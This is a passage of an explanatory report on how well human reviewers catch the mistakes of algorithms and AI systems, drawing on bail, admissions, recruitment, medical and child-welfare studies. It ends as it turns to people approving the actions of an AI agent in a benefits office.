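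Angelova and colleagues also checked whether the judges were pursuing other aims. If low-skill judges had cared mainly about preventing serious crimes, they should have done better when the analysis gave those crimes more weight, but 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm by that measure. The low-skill judges weren't giving up accuracy for racial fairness either, since the more accurate judges also tended to have smaller racial disparities in release. When they analysed defendants separately by race, age, education and severity of charge, at least 74% of judges did worse than the algorithm in every group.

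These checks make it unlikely that the judges' values explain the whole result, but they can't show that misconduct is the right thing to measure. An arrest isn't proof of a crime, and whether someone is arrested depends partly on where the police patrol.

The benefits office faces the same difficulty when a caseworker keeps paying a probably ineligible claimant so that the family doesn't miss its rent. An analyst will count this as a false override if the log contains only "ineligible" and "payment continued". Recording the reason would at least let the agency decide whether it wants caseworkers to make that exception, and count it accordingly.

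## How can an experiment show whether review changes outcomes?

Past records contain only one decision per case, so an analyst has to estimate what would have happened if somebody had decided differently or if nobody had reviewed the case. An experiment can randomly assign similar cases to two procedures and compare the results. The choice of procedures determines whether the experiment measures the value of review.

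### Three comparisons

A decision can come from a person alone, from a system alone, or from a person who sees the system's output. Suppose a different office from the one in the earlier examples tries all three on similar groups of claims.

| Who decides | Wrong decisions per 1,000 claims |
| --- | --- |
| Caseworkers alone | 250 |
| Caseworkers who see the model's recommendation | 220 |
| The model alone | 200 |

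A trial of the first two procedures would show that caseworkers make 30 fewer mistakes with the model, which is useful to an office deciding whether to buy it. But it would not show that the caseworkers add 20 mistakes to the model's own. Only a comparison of the last two rows measures what the reviewers contribute.

This pattern seems to be common. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024) pooled past experiments and found that, on average, people with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two did better alone. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) objects that the way researchers run these experiments may partly explain this result. People who learn the right answer after each case can work out when to trust the AI and when to trust themselves, but they can't do this in a trial without such feedback. However, many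 real reviewers don't get that feedback either.

Many trials leave out the system-alone group because they are designed to test whether advice helps the person. An analyst can sometimes fill the gap afterwards by counting the system's mistakes, if the office has logged every recommendation and later learns the right answers. That doesn't work when the decision itself prevents anyone from learning the right answer, as it does in bail cases.

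### The Dane County trial

At an arrestee's first hearing in Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge chooses between cash bail and a signature bond, which lets the person go without depositing money. An algorithm called the Public Safety Assessment uses the person's age and nine facts about their criminal history to score the risk that they will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A formula then turns the scores into a recommendation.

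From mid-2017 to 2019, researchers decided at random, case by case, whether the judge would see the assessment. A computer calculated it in every case, so the researchers also know what it recommended when the judge didn't see it. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the cases in the trial.

| | Judge without the recommendation | Judge with the recommendation |
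| --- | --- | --- |
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Judge agreed with the algorithm | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Algorithm recommended cash bail | 36.5% | 35.3% |
| Judge imposed cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |

The recommendation influenced the judge, since the judge's agreement with it rose by 5.6 percentage points. But the judge imposed cash bail about as often as before, so the recommendation mainly changed who had to pay it.

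### Did the decisions get better?

The judge can make two kinds of mistake: giving a signature bond to somebody who then commits a crime, and demanding cash from somebody who would have behaved well without it. The court can observe the first kind but not the second, because of the selective labels problem.

Ben-Michael and colleagues use the random assignment to calculate the difference in needless cash bail decisions between the two groups without knowing how many there were in either. Because assignment was random, the groups should contain about the same share of people who would behave well on a signature bond. If the judge gives signature bonds to more of those people in one group, the number facing needless cash bail in that group must be lower by the same amount.

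Imai (2025), one of the researchers, gives the necessary counts in slides for a talk of the same title. (They differ slightly from the published data, in which 25% of arrestees committed a new crime, compared with 28% in the slides.)

| Per 1,000 cases | Without the recommendation | With the recommendation | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Signature bond, then a new crime | 224 | 213 | 11 fewer |
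| Signature bond, no new crime | 524 | 531 | 7 more |
| Needless cash bail | Unknown | Unknown | 7 fewer |

That makes 17 fewer mistakes per 1,000 cases after rounding, a difference that chance could easily produce. By this simple calculation, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 90 fewer mistakes to 55 more. The published analysis, which adjusts for the arrestees' characteristics, also found no significant improvement. The trial therefore gives no good reason to think the recommendation helped, but it can't rule out a moderate benefit or harm.

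### What would the algorithm have done alone?

No group in the trial had the algorithm decide alone, but the researchers could still put limits on how it would have performed. When the judge and the algorithm agree, they are both right or both wrong, so their performance can differ only in cases where they disagree.

In the group where the judge didn't see the algorithm's recommendation, the algorithm recommended cash bail for 195 people to whom the judge gave signature bonds. The court could observe how those people behaved. Suppose 135 of them stayed out of trouble and 60 didn't. The algorithm would then have made 75 more mistakes than the judge on these cases.

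The algorithm also recommended signature bonds for 89 people on whom the judge imposed cash bail, and we don't know how they would have behaved on a signature bond. If all 89 would have behaved well, the algorithm would have made 14 fewer mistakes than the judge overall. If all 89 would have committed crimes, it would have made 164 more. The true difference must lie between these figures, and the other half of the trial narrows the range because the judge in that half gave signature bonds to a larger share of the people for whom the algorithm recommended them.

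Using the real outcomes, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the algorithm alone would have imposed substantially more needless cash bail than the judge. The algorithm and the judge generally did not differ significantly in how many people would have committed a crime on a signature bond. The results were similar when they compared the algorithm with the judge who had seen its recommendation, and this comparison measures what review adds. This judge seems to have protected some people from needless cash bail.

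Whether that made the judge better overall depends on how bad each mistake is. When the outcome is any new crime, the unaided judge was clearly better than the algorithm if a needless cash bail decision is at least 1.78 times as bad as a signature bond followed by a crime. If the two are equally bad, the data don't show which was better. The 2024 version of *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* also covers violent crime, and on that outcome the judge was clearly better even if a needless cash bail decision is only 0.35 times as bad. The researchers tried weights from 0.01 to 100 and found none at which the algorithm was clearly better.

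They also gave the algorithm's inputs to Llama 3, an open language model, and asked it to decide. Its decisions were also harsher than the judge's. Llama 3 is now far behind the best models, and it was given none of the other information the judge had, so the result is weak evidence about what a current model could do with a full case file.

### Why do the two bail studies disagree?

Angelova and colleagues estimated that 90% of the bail judges they studied did worse than an algorithm when they overrode it. The Dane County study addressed a different question, so its result doesn't contradict this estimate, even though it looks like the opposite.

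The most important difference between the two studies is probably how they treat the algorithm's harshness. In Dane County, the algorithm recommended cash bail for more than a third of arrestees, while the judge imposed it on a quarter. Some of the algorithm's extra mistakes may come from a cut-off that is too strict, which the county could adjust without changing the scores. So the algorithm might rank arrestees by risk better than the judge does and still do worse in Ben-Michael and colleagues' comparison. Angelova and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate.

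Fixing the release rate also removes the need to weigh the two mistakes against each other. If a judge and an algorithm each release 80 of 100 people, the one that releases fewer who misbehave must also detain fewer who would have behaved well, so it is better whatever the weights. In Dane County the algorithm was harsher than the judge, so which was better depends on how much needless cash bail matters.

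The number of judges matters too. Angelova and colleagues studied 62 judges. The article on Dane County, Wisconsin, describes "the same human judge" deciding with and without the recommendation, so its results may reflect one person's skill. If one judge in ten does better than an algorithm, it wouldn't be very surprising if this judge were one of them.

The Dane County judge may also have known more than the judges in the other study, who relied mostly on a written report. According to Imai, a police officer's affidavit describes the arrest, and a defence attorney may tell the judge about the arrestee's family and job. The outcomes differ as well, since one study combined missed court dates and new arrests while the other analysed each kind of misconduct separately.

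In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed research on algorithmic tools in criminal courts and concluded that the tools have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions. They also found little evidence about when judges' overrides make decisions better or worse. A court that wants to know whether its judges improve on its algorithm would need to run its own trial.

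### Do reviewers pass on arbitrary differences?

Two models that are equally accurate overall can give the same person different scores, for instance because their developers trained them on different years of data. If human review protects people from these arbitrary differences, a person's outcome shouldn't depend on which model an organisation uses.

Lee, Alvero and colleagues tested this at a selective US university in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026). They built two similarly accurate models that scored applicants from 1 to 10 on their chances of admission. For each of 19,545 applications, they chose at random which model's score the admissions officers would see. The models gave different scores to 73.2% of applicants, and the average difference across the whole pool was about one and a half points.

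Among applicants on whom the models disagreed, showing the higher score raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.21). Lee and colleagues conclude that the score officers saw had little effect on their decisions, and say the data rule out effects larger than about one percentage point. But the university admitted only about 4% of these applicants, so the trial doesn't rule out an effect that would increase a person's chances by as much as about a quarter.

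The results also show no steady pattern as the gap between the scores grows. When the first model's score was three points higher than the second's, the university admitted 5.3% of applicants whose officers saw the higher score and 1.6% of those whose officers saw the lower one. (The paper's table gives this difference a minus sign, which seems to be an error.) But when the gap was five points, applicants were admitted less often if officers saw the higher score, whichever model it came from. If the scores had swayed the officers, bigger gaps should have had bigger effects.

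Lee and colleagues give two possible explanations for their result. The officers may have used the scores sensibly and discounted small differences, or they may have hardly looked at them. If they hardly looked, they would have protected applicants from arbitrary scores, but the university would have gained little from having the scores. Applicants with higher scores did get in more often, but this doesn't show that officers used the scores. The models were trained to predict the university's own decisions, so the pattern would appear even if every officer ignored them.

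This design works even if nobody knows the right decision, and in college admissions there may not be one. But it can't show whether the officers chose well.

### What changes with practice?

A reviewer may treat a system differently after six months than on the first day. In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) reviewed 274 trials that compared assisted with unassisted decisions and found that only 51 examined how the effect changes with repeated use. They propose measuring four effects, illustrated below with invented numbers from the benefits office.

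| Caseworkers' experience of the model | Right decisions |
| --- | --- |
| Have never used it | 80% |
| Use it for the first time today | 86% |
| Have used it for six months | 82% |
| Used it for six months and lost it today | 77% |

The *immediate effect* is a gain of 6 points. The *habituation effect*, the change that comes from long use, is a loss of 4. The *global effect* is their sum, a gain of 2 points compared with never having the model. The *skilling effect* is a loss of 3 points, because caseworkers who have relied on the model do worse without it than those who never had it. A one-day trial would measure only the immediate effect.

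Deciding case by case whether to show an algorithm's recommendation, as the Dane County researchers did, can also give the wrong answer. Suppose an algorithm is right 80% of the time, and long use makes people 20 percentage points more likely to follow it, whether it is right or wrong. In a simple model by Wang and Baiocchi, this would raise the share of correct decisions by 12 points. But if a trial shows the recommendation in only half the cases, people develop only half the habit, and the trial misses 6 of those 12 points. If people instead learn to ignore an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, the same design makes it look more helpful than it would be in constant use. An earlier test of the Dane County data found no sign that one case affected the next, but Wang and Baiocchi note that the test may have been too weak to detect such an effect.

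Their solution is to randomise decision-makers instead of cases. Some always have the system, some never do, and others gain or lose it at different times. In simulations where users came to follow the system more over time, this design needed more than about 175 decision-makers to estimate the global effect more accurately than case-by-case assignment if the habit was strong, and more than about 3,700 if it was weak. The median trial in their review had 89. An office with 20 caseworkers could still compare early results with late ones, but it would have trouble separating habituation from other changes over the same months.

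### Skipping some reviews at random

The most direct way to test a review step is to skip it for some randomly chosen cases. If the benefits model is wrong about 20% of flags and review reduces wrong decisions to 12%, the office would need about 325 flags with review and 325 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Skipping review for an experiment can harm people. If the office carries out suspensions without review, about 65 of the 325 claimants will lose their benefits by mistake, compared with 26 if caseworkers check their files first. It would be hard to justify wrongly suspending 39 more people just to measure the effect of review. Skipping review is easier to defend when mistakes do little harm and are easy to reverse, or when the office doesn't know whether review helps.

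The office can often test review without skipping it for any cases. If an auditor can establish from payslips who was eligible, the office can check both the model's flag and the caseworker's decision against the auditor's finding. Skipping review is more useful for studying outcomes that an audit can't reconstruct, such as whether review leads to fewer appeals or more missed rent payments.

If an office has time to review only 600 of a month's 1,000 flags, it can choose those 600 at random instead of taking them in the order they arrive. This leaves no more people without a review than before, and it makes the reviewed and unreviewed groups comparable. But the office then can't prioritize the flags most likely to be wrong. It could compromise by always reviewing the most doubtful flags and choosing at random from the rest.

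Similar ethical questions arise when researchers vary what reviewers see. Lee and colleagues thought it would be wrong to show officers a deliberately unfavourable score, so they used two models that they considered equally defensible. But they acknowledge that the design had real consequences for applicants who happened to get the lower of their two scores.

### Asking a second reviewer

In a blind second review, another caseworker decides the same case without seeing the model's recommendation or the first caseworker's decision. If the first group of caseworkers dismisses 4% of flags and the second group dismisses 15%, the recommendation is probably influencing the first group. A third person can then investigate the cases where the two caseworkers disagree. The office can do this before it stops any payments, so nobody has to go without a review.

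The agreement rate needs careful interpretation because two caseworkers can agree by chance or because they make the same mistake. If each dismisses 16% of flags at random, they will still agree on 73% of cases, because both confirm most flags. Two Michigan examiners would have agreed by making the same mistake if both had averaged a claimant's wages over a quarter.

### Planting known mistakes

Seeded cases test the catch rate directly. Airport security has an established version called threat image projection, in which software inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. The screener has to react as if the threat were real, and then finds out it was a test. The airport gets a record of how many threats each screener notices, and the screeners get regular practice with objects they would otherwise rarely see.

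A small number of seeded cases can support a strong conclusion if the reviewer catches all of them. If the true catch rate were 95%, the chance of catching 59 out of 59 would be 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. A perfect score on 59 cases therefore supports a catch rate above 95%, with 95% confidence.

| To support a catch rate above | Seeded mistakes needed, all caught |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 5 |
| 80% | 14 |
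| 90% | 29 |
| 95% | 59 |
| 99% | 299 |

A single miss raises the number of seeded mistakes needed for the 95% claim from 59 to 93. The test also needs more cases when reviewers have a middling catch rate. If the benefits caseworkers catch 60% of seeded mistakes, the office needs to seed about 100 mistakes to be reasonably sure that the true rate is above one-half, the point at which its specification calls for a redesign.

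The office needs to seed correct flags as well, because a caseworker who dismisses every flag will catch every mistaken one. For the cautious reviewer discussed earlier, who catches 40% of mistakes when 5% of outputs are wrong, review does more harm than good once the false override rate exceeds about 2.1%. To show that the rate is below this, the reviewer would have to accept about 140 correct outputs in a row.

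These figures apply only to mistakes like the ones the office planted. Suppose the office creates wrong flags by swapping two claimants' wage records. A caseworker may immediately notice the wrong name but miss a real error that puts the right person's wages in the wrong month. If 70% of real mistakes resemble the planted ones, and caseworkers catch 95% of those and 20% of the rest, they catch about 73% of real mistakes overall.

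The office can make the test more realistic by using old flags that an audit has shown to be wrong. But it can't plant a kind of mistake that nobody has recognised. Michigan's managers would have had no reason to include wage averaging in a test while the state still considered it correct. The random audits in the specification are better at finding such mistakes because they start from real cases.

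Seeded files are also a poor way to test caseworkers' calls to claimants. If the claimant is invented, nobody will answer, and a caseworker who calls will discover the test. Unless a colleague plays the claimant, the office will be testing only how well caseworkers read files, which may be the less valuable part of their work.

Planting mistakes can also change how people work. Searchers tend to miss more targets when targets are rare, so planting many mistakes may make caseworkers more alert than usual. A short test could therefore overstate the share of mistakes they normally catch, though the added alertness may be a good reason to keep planting mistakes permanently.

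The office should tell caseworkers that it uses seeded cases, but not which ones they are. It also has to remove each seeded case before the case can trigger a letter or stop a payment. If managers use the results to punish individuals, caseworkers will have a reason to dismiss any case that looks like a test, and some real claimants who were never eligible will keep their payments.

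## How well do reviewers catch the system's mistakes?

In published experiments, reviewers usually catch some of a system's mistakes. But when the system is better at the task than they are, they also tend to overrule so many of its correct answers that the system would have done better alone. The most encouraging result comes from experienced staff who had information the system lacked.

### Averages over many experiments

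The 2024 meta-analysis *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so most resemble a review step. On average, the human and AI together performed 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of them did better alone.

That average hides two opposite results. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46 standard deviations. Where the AI was better, the combination fell 0.54 below it. The meta-analysis describes two tasks that researchers tested with the same design and equally accurate AI:

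| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

One possible explanation is that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust their own opinion. If so, when an agency automates a decision because the system outperforms its staff, those same staff are poorly placed to check the system.

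Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated their earlier analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers. Across 420 papers, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few experimenters had tested the AI by itself. Vaccaro and colleagues checked just 30 papers by hand at each stage, so some of the numbers may be wrong. Still, the two analyses reached similar results and share almost no studies.

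Both analyses set a demanding standard, since an office choosing in advance between its staff and its system may not know which is better. The averages also can't show whether people missed the AI's mistakes or changed its right answers. Finding that out requires looking at individual experiments.

### Students who left the worst errors alone

In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) asked 292 people in Switzerland, most of them students, to predict how well American high school students had done in a maths test. Participants saw nine facts about each student and a recommended prediction from either an algorithm or another person. Of the participants, 184 could adjust the recommendation, while the other 108 had to submit it unchanged.

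The adjustments made the predictions slightly worse, raising the average error from 17.4 to 18.0 percentile points. Participants also adjusted the worst recommendations less often than the others, and by smaller amounts. They adjusted 60% of the worst quarter of recommendations, which were at least 26 points off, and 64% of the rest. When they did adjust, they moved the worst quarter by 9.6 points on average and the rest by 11.3.

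A gap of four percentage points is small, but the participants had little chance of doing better because they saw the same nine facts the algorithm had used. Those facts can't distinguish a student who scores far above expectations from others with the same profile. The participants also got no feedback.

People also corrected the large errors less when the recommendation came from another person, so the problem wasn't specific to algorithms. The option to adjust also raised the share of choices in favour of the algorithm over an equally accurate person from 66% to 73%.

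### Recruiters with better and worse AI

Reviewers might also pay less attention as a system improves. Dell'Acqua's working paper *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* tested this on 181 professional recruiters. Each judged the mathematical ability of 44 job applicants, which an international skills test had measured. Recruiters were told roughly how accurate their AI was and got feedback on the first 12 applications, which didn't count. The table covers the other 32 and leaves out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

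| AI assistance | AI alone | Recruiters' accuracy | Seconds per application |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 72% | 20 |
| Weaker AI | 75% | 75% | 30 |
| Better AI | 85% | 74% | 19 |
| Perfect AI | 100% | 85% | 19 |

Dell'Acqua concludes that people stop paying attention when AI is too good, and that an organisation may get better results from a worse one. But recruiters with the better AI spent about as long on each application as those with no AI, while those with the weaker AI took 50% longer. A warning about frequent mistakes seems to have made people more careful than usual.

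The evidence that the weaker AI led to better decisions is also thin. On the yes-or-no choice, the difference between the two groups could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.52). It approached significance only on a second measure that gave more credit for confident right answers (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the statistical controls).

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that the recruiters with the better AI would have been right 85% of the time if they had always followed it. On this task, that is a better argument for removing the recruiters than for weakening the AI. Collins also notes that the instructions differed in wording as well as in the accuracy figure. They described the better AI as performing "very well" with "a few" mistakes and the weaker one as performing "well" with "some" mistakes, which may explain part of the difference in effort.

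The recruiters with the perfect AI, by contrast, trusted it too little. They knew it was right more than 99% of the time but followed it in only about 85% of cases, and they were wrong nearly every time they didn't follow it.

### Doctors with a failing AI

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested what happens when a good system malfunctions. With an AI's help, 48 participants classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Of these participants, whom the paper calls physicians, 18 were final-year medical students and only 11 were experienced doctors. All 48 had read that the AI was 96% accurate.

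The AI was right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. For these last ten, the researchers also paired each sound with the picture of a different recording, as a further sign that something was wrong.

The participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. There were only two possible answers and the AI's was always wrong in the last block, so participants caught 58% of its mistakes there. Half the participants had to give their own answer to each recording before seeing the AI's, and the accuracy of these first answers stayed about the same throughout. In the last three blocks, these first answers were more accurate than the answers participants gave after seeing the AI's.

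Only six of the 48 participants mentioned unprompted that the AI was failing, and 18 did when the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed. A person can reject many wrong answers one at a time without concluding that the system has a fault and reporting it.

These reviewers lowered accuracy by about 9 points when the AI worked well and raised it by 58 when it failed completely. If those were the only two possibilities, review would improve average accuracy only if the AI was broken more than about 13% of the time. A hospital that noticed the breakdown could do better by switching the AI off. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers should use monitoring tools to look for such failures, because a doctor seeing one patient can't detect shifts that appear across many.

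Real failures may be harder to notice than this one, because the AI collapsed unusually fast, within 40 recordings. But they may also be easier to notice, because the participants had no patient in front of them, no vital signs, and nobody to ask how the patient felt.

### Call workers who corrected for wrong scores

Researchers had a rare chance to study real reviewers of a faulty system in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Workers on its child welfare hotline decide which calls the county should investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that uses administrative records to score each call from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child will come to harm. The tool labelled the highest-risk calls "mandatory" investigations, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to decline them. Because of a technical fault, the tool calculated some of its inputs wrongly and displayed the wrong score.

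*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores workers saw with the ones the tool should have shown. Its data cover 11,802 calls from before and after the launch. Workers investigated 66% of all calls labelled mandatory, but only 57% of those that shouldn't have had the label.

The workers declined 43% of the wrong labels and up to a third of the right ones, a real but modest difference. Declining a correctly labelled call isn't necessarily a mistake, because the score leaves out some of what matters. For example, the caller may have told the worker that somebody has already dealt with the problem.

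Workers did better when the displayed score was too low. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher, and about 30% of the others. The investigations suggest that they chose well. The county later offered services to more than half of the families whose score had been too low, compared with 15% of the others in that range. These outcomes exist only for calls that workers chose to investigate. When the score was too high, workers distinguished wrong scores from correct ones similarly well only in the top range.

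"Wrong" here means that the score differed from what the tool should have calculated, and even the correct score may have been a poor guide to a child's safety. The workers could also have achieved all this without noticing that any score was wrong. Someone who listens to the call, reads the family's history and gives the score only some weight will investigate riskier families more often, whatever the score is.

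That is still useful protection, and De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest two reasons for it. The workers could consult the original records, which were correct even when the tool had misread them, and they had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. It is unclear whether workers hired after 2016 would have done as well.

### Trials that test what AI adds to doctors

The Swedish mammography trial is one of the largest successes of humans and AI working together, but it did not measure how well radiologists catch the AI's mistakes. About 106,000 women were randomly assigned to screening by radiologists with AI or by two radiologists without it (Gommers et al., 2026, *The Lancet*). Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and did not produce more false alarms.

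Both groups had radiologists, so the difference of 6.7 percentage points measures the effect of adding the AI and leaves the radiologists' own contribution unknown. They may have dismissed many of the AI's false alarms, or some real cancers it had found.

In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, five cardiologists read 200 heart scans, half of which showed a severely narrowed valve. The AI gave every severe case a high probability of being severe. Without it, the cardiologists misdiagnosed severe cases 20.6% of the time, and with it they did only slightly better. Most of their errors involved a type of severe case that is harder to recognise, and these errors persisted even though the AI had given the right diagnosis.

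So a doctor who reviews an AI's output can err by trusting it too little as well as too much. The cardiologists read the scans faster and more consistently with the AI, which may justify using it, but neither benefit is evidence that they corrected its mistakes.

### Why do reviewers miss mistakes?

Checking takes effort, and a reviewer may reasonably decide it isn't worth it. Dell'Acqua models this with a recruiter who can either follow the AI without effort or make an effort and find the right answer for certain. Suppose the effort is as unwelcome to the recruiter as a 10% chance of being wrong. If the AI has a 20% chance of being wrong, the recruiter checks and is always right. If a better AI has only a 5% chance of being wrong, the recruiter stops checking and is wrong 5% of the time.

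The model assumes that effort always leads to the right answer, which is far from true of recruiters who were right 72% of the time when working alone. But it explains how attention could fall without anybody being lazy. It also suggests that telling people to concentrate won't help much unless the employer changes what they gain from checking or how long checking takes.

AHRQ, the US agency for healthcare research, warns that clinicians rely too much on automation, especially when they are short of time or have a high workload. It adds that employers often introduce AI to reduce the mental effort of a job, and that clinicians may achieve that reduction by reviewing the AI's output less carefully. A benefits office that expects its caseworkers to handle twice as many files because a model has read them first may also be encouraging less careful review.

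Long reliance on a system can also weaken the skill needed to check it. AHRQ gives the example of a radiologist who gradually loses confidence or ability in reading scans without an algorithm. In the heart-sound trial, participants who judged before seeing the AI's answer became less sure of their own first answers as the AI got worse, although those answers were no less accurate. They may have assumed that the growing disagreement was due to their own mistakes. The trial, with 40 recordings, was too short to show whether their skill would also have declined.

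With feedback, they could have learned who was right. In the benefits office, though, selective labels make caseworkers more likely to hear about a flag they wrongly dismissed than about one they wrongly confirmed, so they could learn that confirming is safer. Even good feedback may not be enough, since Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) report in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* that physicians struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions.

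### Does it help to judge first?

Asking reviewers for their own answer before they see the system's answer is meant to prevent anchoring, the tendency to start from a suggestion and adjust too little.

Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, tested this with 150 people in Spain, who read witness statements and rated the probability of a defendant's guilt as high, medium or low. In the last of three cases, the AI's assessment contradicted the evidence. One group saw this assessment before judging guilt themselves. The other group judged first, then saw it and could confirm or change their judgement.

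| Correct answers in the case where the AI was wrong | Judged first | Saw the AI first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Own judgement, without the AI's assessment on the screen | 66% | 37% |
| Answer with the AI's assessment on the screen | 43% | 34% |

Participants who judged first gave much better first answers, but many then abandoned them. The remaining 9-point difference in the second row could easily be due to chance. The difference almost disappeared in a second experiment with 260 people, more cases and clearer evidence. There, 31% of those who judged first got all three misleading cases right, compared with 30% of the others.

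Few people adopted the AI's wrong answer. Of the 74 who judged first in the first experiment, 32 ended with the right answer, 10 agreed with the AI, and 32 chose "medium". A log would record the "medium" answers as overrides, even though they didn't correct the mistake.

In the heart-sound trial, the participants who judged first did no better overall. In the last block they did worse, with 52% correct compared with 65% for those who had seen the AI's answer from the start. Agudo and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which judging first helped, one on predicting defendants' behaviour before trial and one on identifying ingredients in food. Judging first therefore helps in some settings, but an office shouldn't assume it will help in its own.

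Reviewers' first answers may be more useful if someone else acts on them. In the first Spanish experiment, at least 49 of the 74 people who judged first disagreed with the AI when it was wrong. If a third person had reviewed every disagreement, those 49 could have led to the right decision even if the people later changed their minds. Agudo and colleagues recommend a similar process in which the human decides first, the AI gives a second opinion, and an auditor or committee resolves any differences. The extra work depends on how often the human and the AI disagree when the AI is right.

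### What explanations and training achieve

In the 2024 meta-analysis, neither explanations nor statements of the AI's confidence made a significant difference, although designers often hope explanations will help reviewers notice when a system's reasoning is bad. In the 2026 analysis of generative AI, people improved more on their own performance when the AI explained its answers.

That improvement isn't evidence that they caught more mistakes, because an explanation that persuades people to accept the answers of an AI more accurate than they are will raise their accuracy, even if it also makes them more likely to accept its wrong answers. Vaccaro and colleagues also warn that experiments with explanations may differ from those without them in other ways.

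De-Arteaga and colleagues saw a similar risk in Allegheny County. If the tool had displayed its inputs, workers might have spotted the fault, or they might have trusted the display and stopped looking at the original records, which would have made things worse. They also mention a study of Facebook's news feed in which explanations helped people understand how the system worked, but didn't help them judge whether its output was correct.

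An explanation probably helps most when the reviewer can check it against something else. A caseworker who reads "The wage record shows earnings in March" knows which payslip to ask for, but one who reads "High risk, based on 43 factors" has no clear next step.

Training in AI hasn't prevented the problem either. The newsletter AI-Rx describes a trial in which physicians with such training diagnosed six cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions. Those whose suggestions contained deliberate errors in three of the cases scored an average of 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for those whose suggestions had no errors. Both groups seem to have had the training, so the trial can't show whether it helped.

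Experience in the task itself has had mixed effects. It made no difference in the heart-sound trial. In the recruitment study, the benefit of the weaker AI came mainly from experienced recruiters, who were more willing to go against its advice, but this willingness hurt them when the AI was perfect. Experience therefore seems to make people more willing to disagree with the system, which helps only if the system is wrong often enough and they can tell when it is.

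Teaching caseworkers about the model's particular weaknesses may be more useful to the benefits office than teaching them about AI in general. A caseworker who knows that the model dates wages by when the employer paid them has something specific to look for. None of these experiments tested that kind of training.

### From the laboratory to the workplace

Laboratory experiments could make reviewers look better or worse than they are at work. In most of them, the AI is often wrong. It was wrong in a third of the Spanish cases, and in 15% or 25% of the job applications for recruiters with imperfect AI. Frequent mistakes may keep people alert, as planted ones can, so these results may overstate how well people would catch the mistakes of a system that is wrong once in a thousand cases.

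Participants may also be less skilled or less motivated than professionals. Vaccaro and colleagues found that people recruited through online task platforms gained less from AI than other participants did. But professionals can miss mistakes too. In *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021), physicians diagnosed chest X-rays with advice that was sometimes inaccurate. According to a post about the study, *Investigating physician trust in AI systems*, the physicians couldn't effectively filter out the bad advice.

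Even studies of doctors usually take place outside normal practice. According to Medical Economics, a 2026 paper on AI in medicine acknowledges that most of its evidence comes from simulated exam cases rather than real patient encounters. A simulation normally gives the doctor and the AI the same written case, so the doctor can't examine the patient and find something new.

People may defer to a system more at work than in an experiment. Agudo and colleagues modelled their task on RisCanvi, which assesses prisoners' risk of reoffending in Catalonia. Officials there reportedly disagree with RisCanvi only 3.2% of the time, but that figure covers all its assessments, right and wrong. It can't be compared with the result of the first experiment, in which more than four in five participants rejected the AI's assessment of a single case, chosen because the AI was wrong.

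The reviewer's ability to check the answer, as a caseworker can with a payslip, probably matters more than whether the setting is a laboratory. Vaccaro and colleagues also found better results when people and AI did different parts of a task, although few of the older experiments had tried this. The benefits office could divide the work by having the model find mismatched records and the caseworkers establish the dates.

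With 40 minutes per file and a telephone, the office's caseworkers would be in a similar position to the call workers in Allegheny County. If the office cut the time to five minutes, they would, like the students in Switzerland, have little information beyond the records the model had already used.

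## What can a person add when approving the actions of an AI agent?

Suppose the benefits office replaces its model with an AI agent, a system that can act through software tools as well as make predictions. For each flagged claim, the agent looks up the wage record, emails the employer to ask when the person did the work, corrects the dates and drafts a letter. It asks a caseworker for approval before it contacts anyone outside the office. When the agent asks to send what looks like a routine email to an employer, the caseworker may remember from a phone call that the employer is the claimant's former husband and that she doesn't want him to have her new address, which the email includes.

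The caseworker had one flag to check, whereas the agent makes a series of small requests that may cause harm in combination.

### When every step looks harmless

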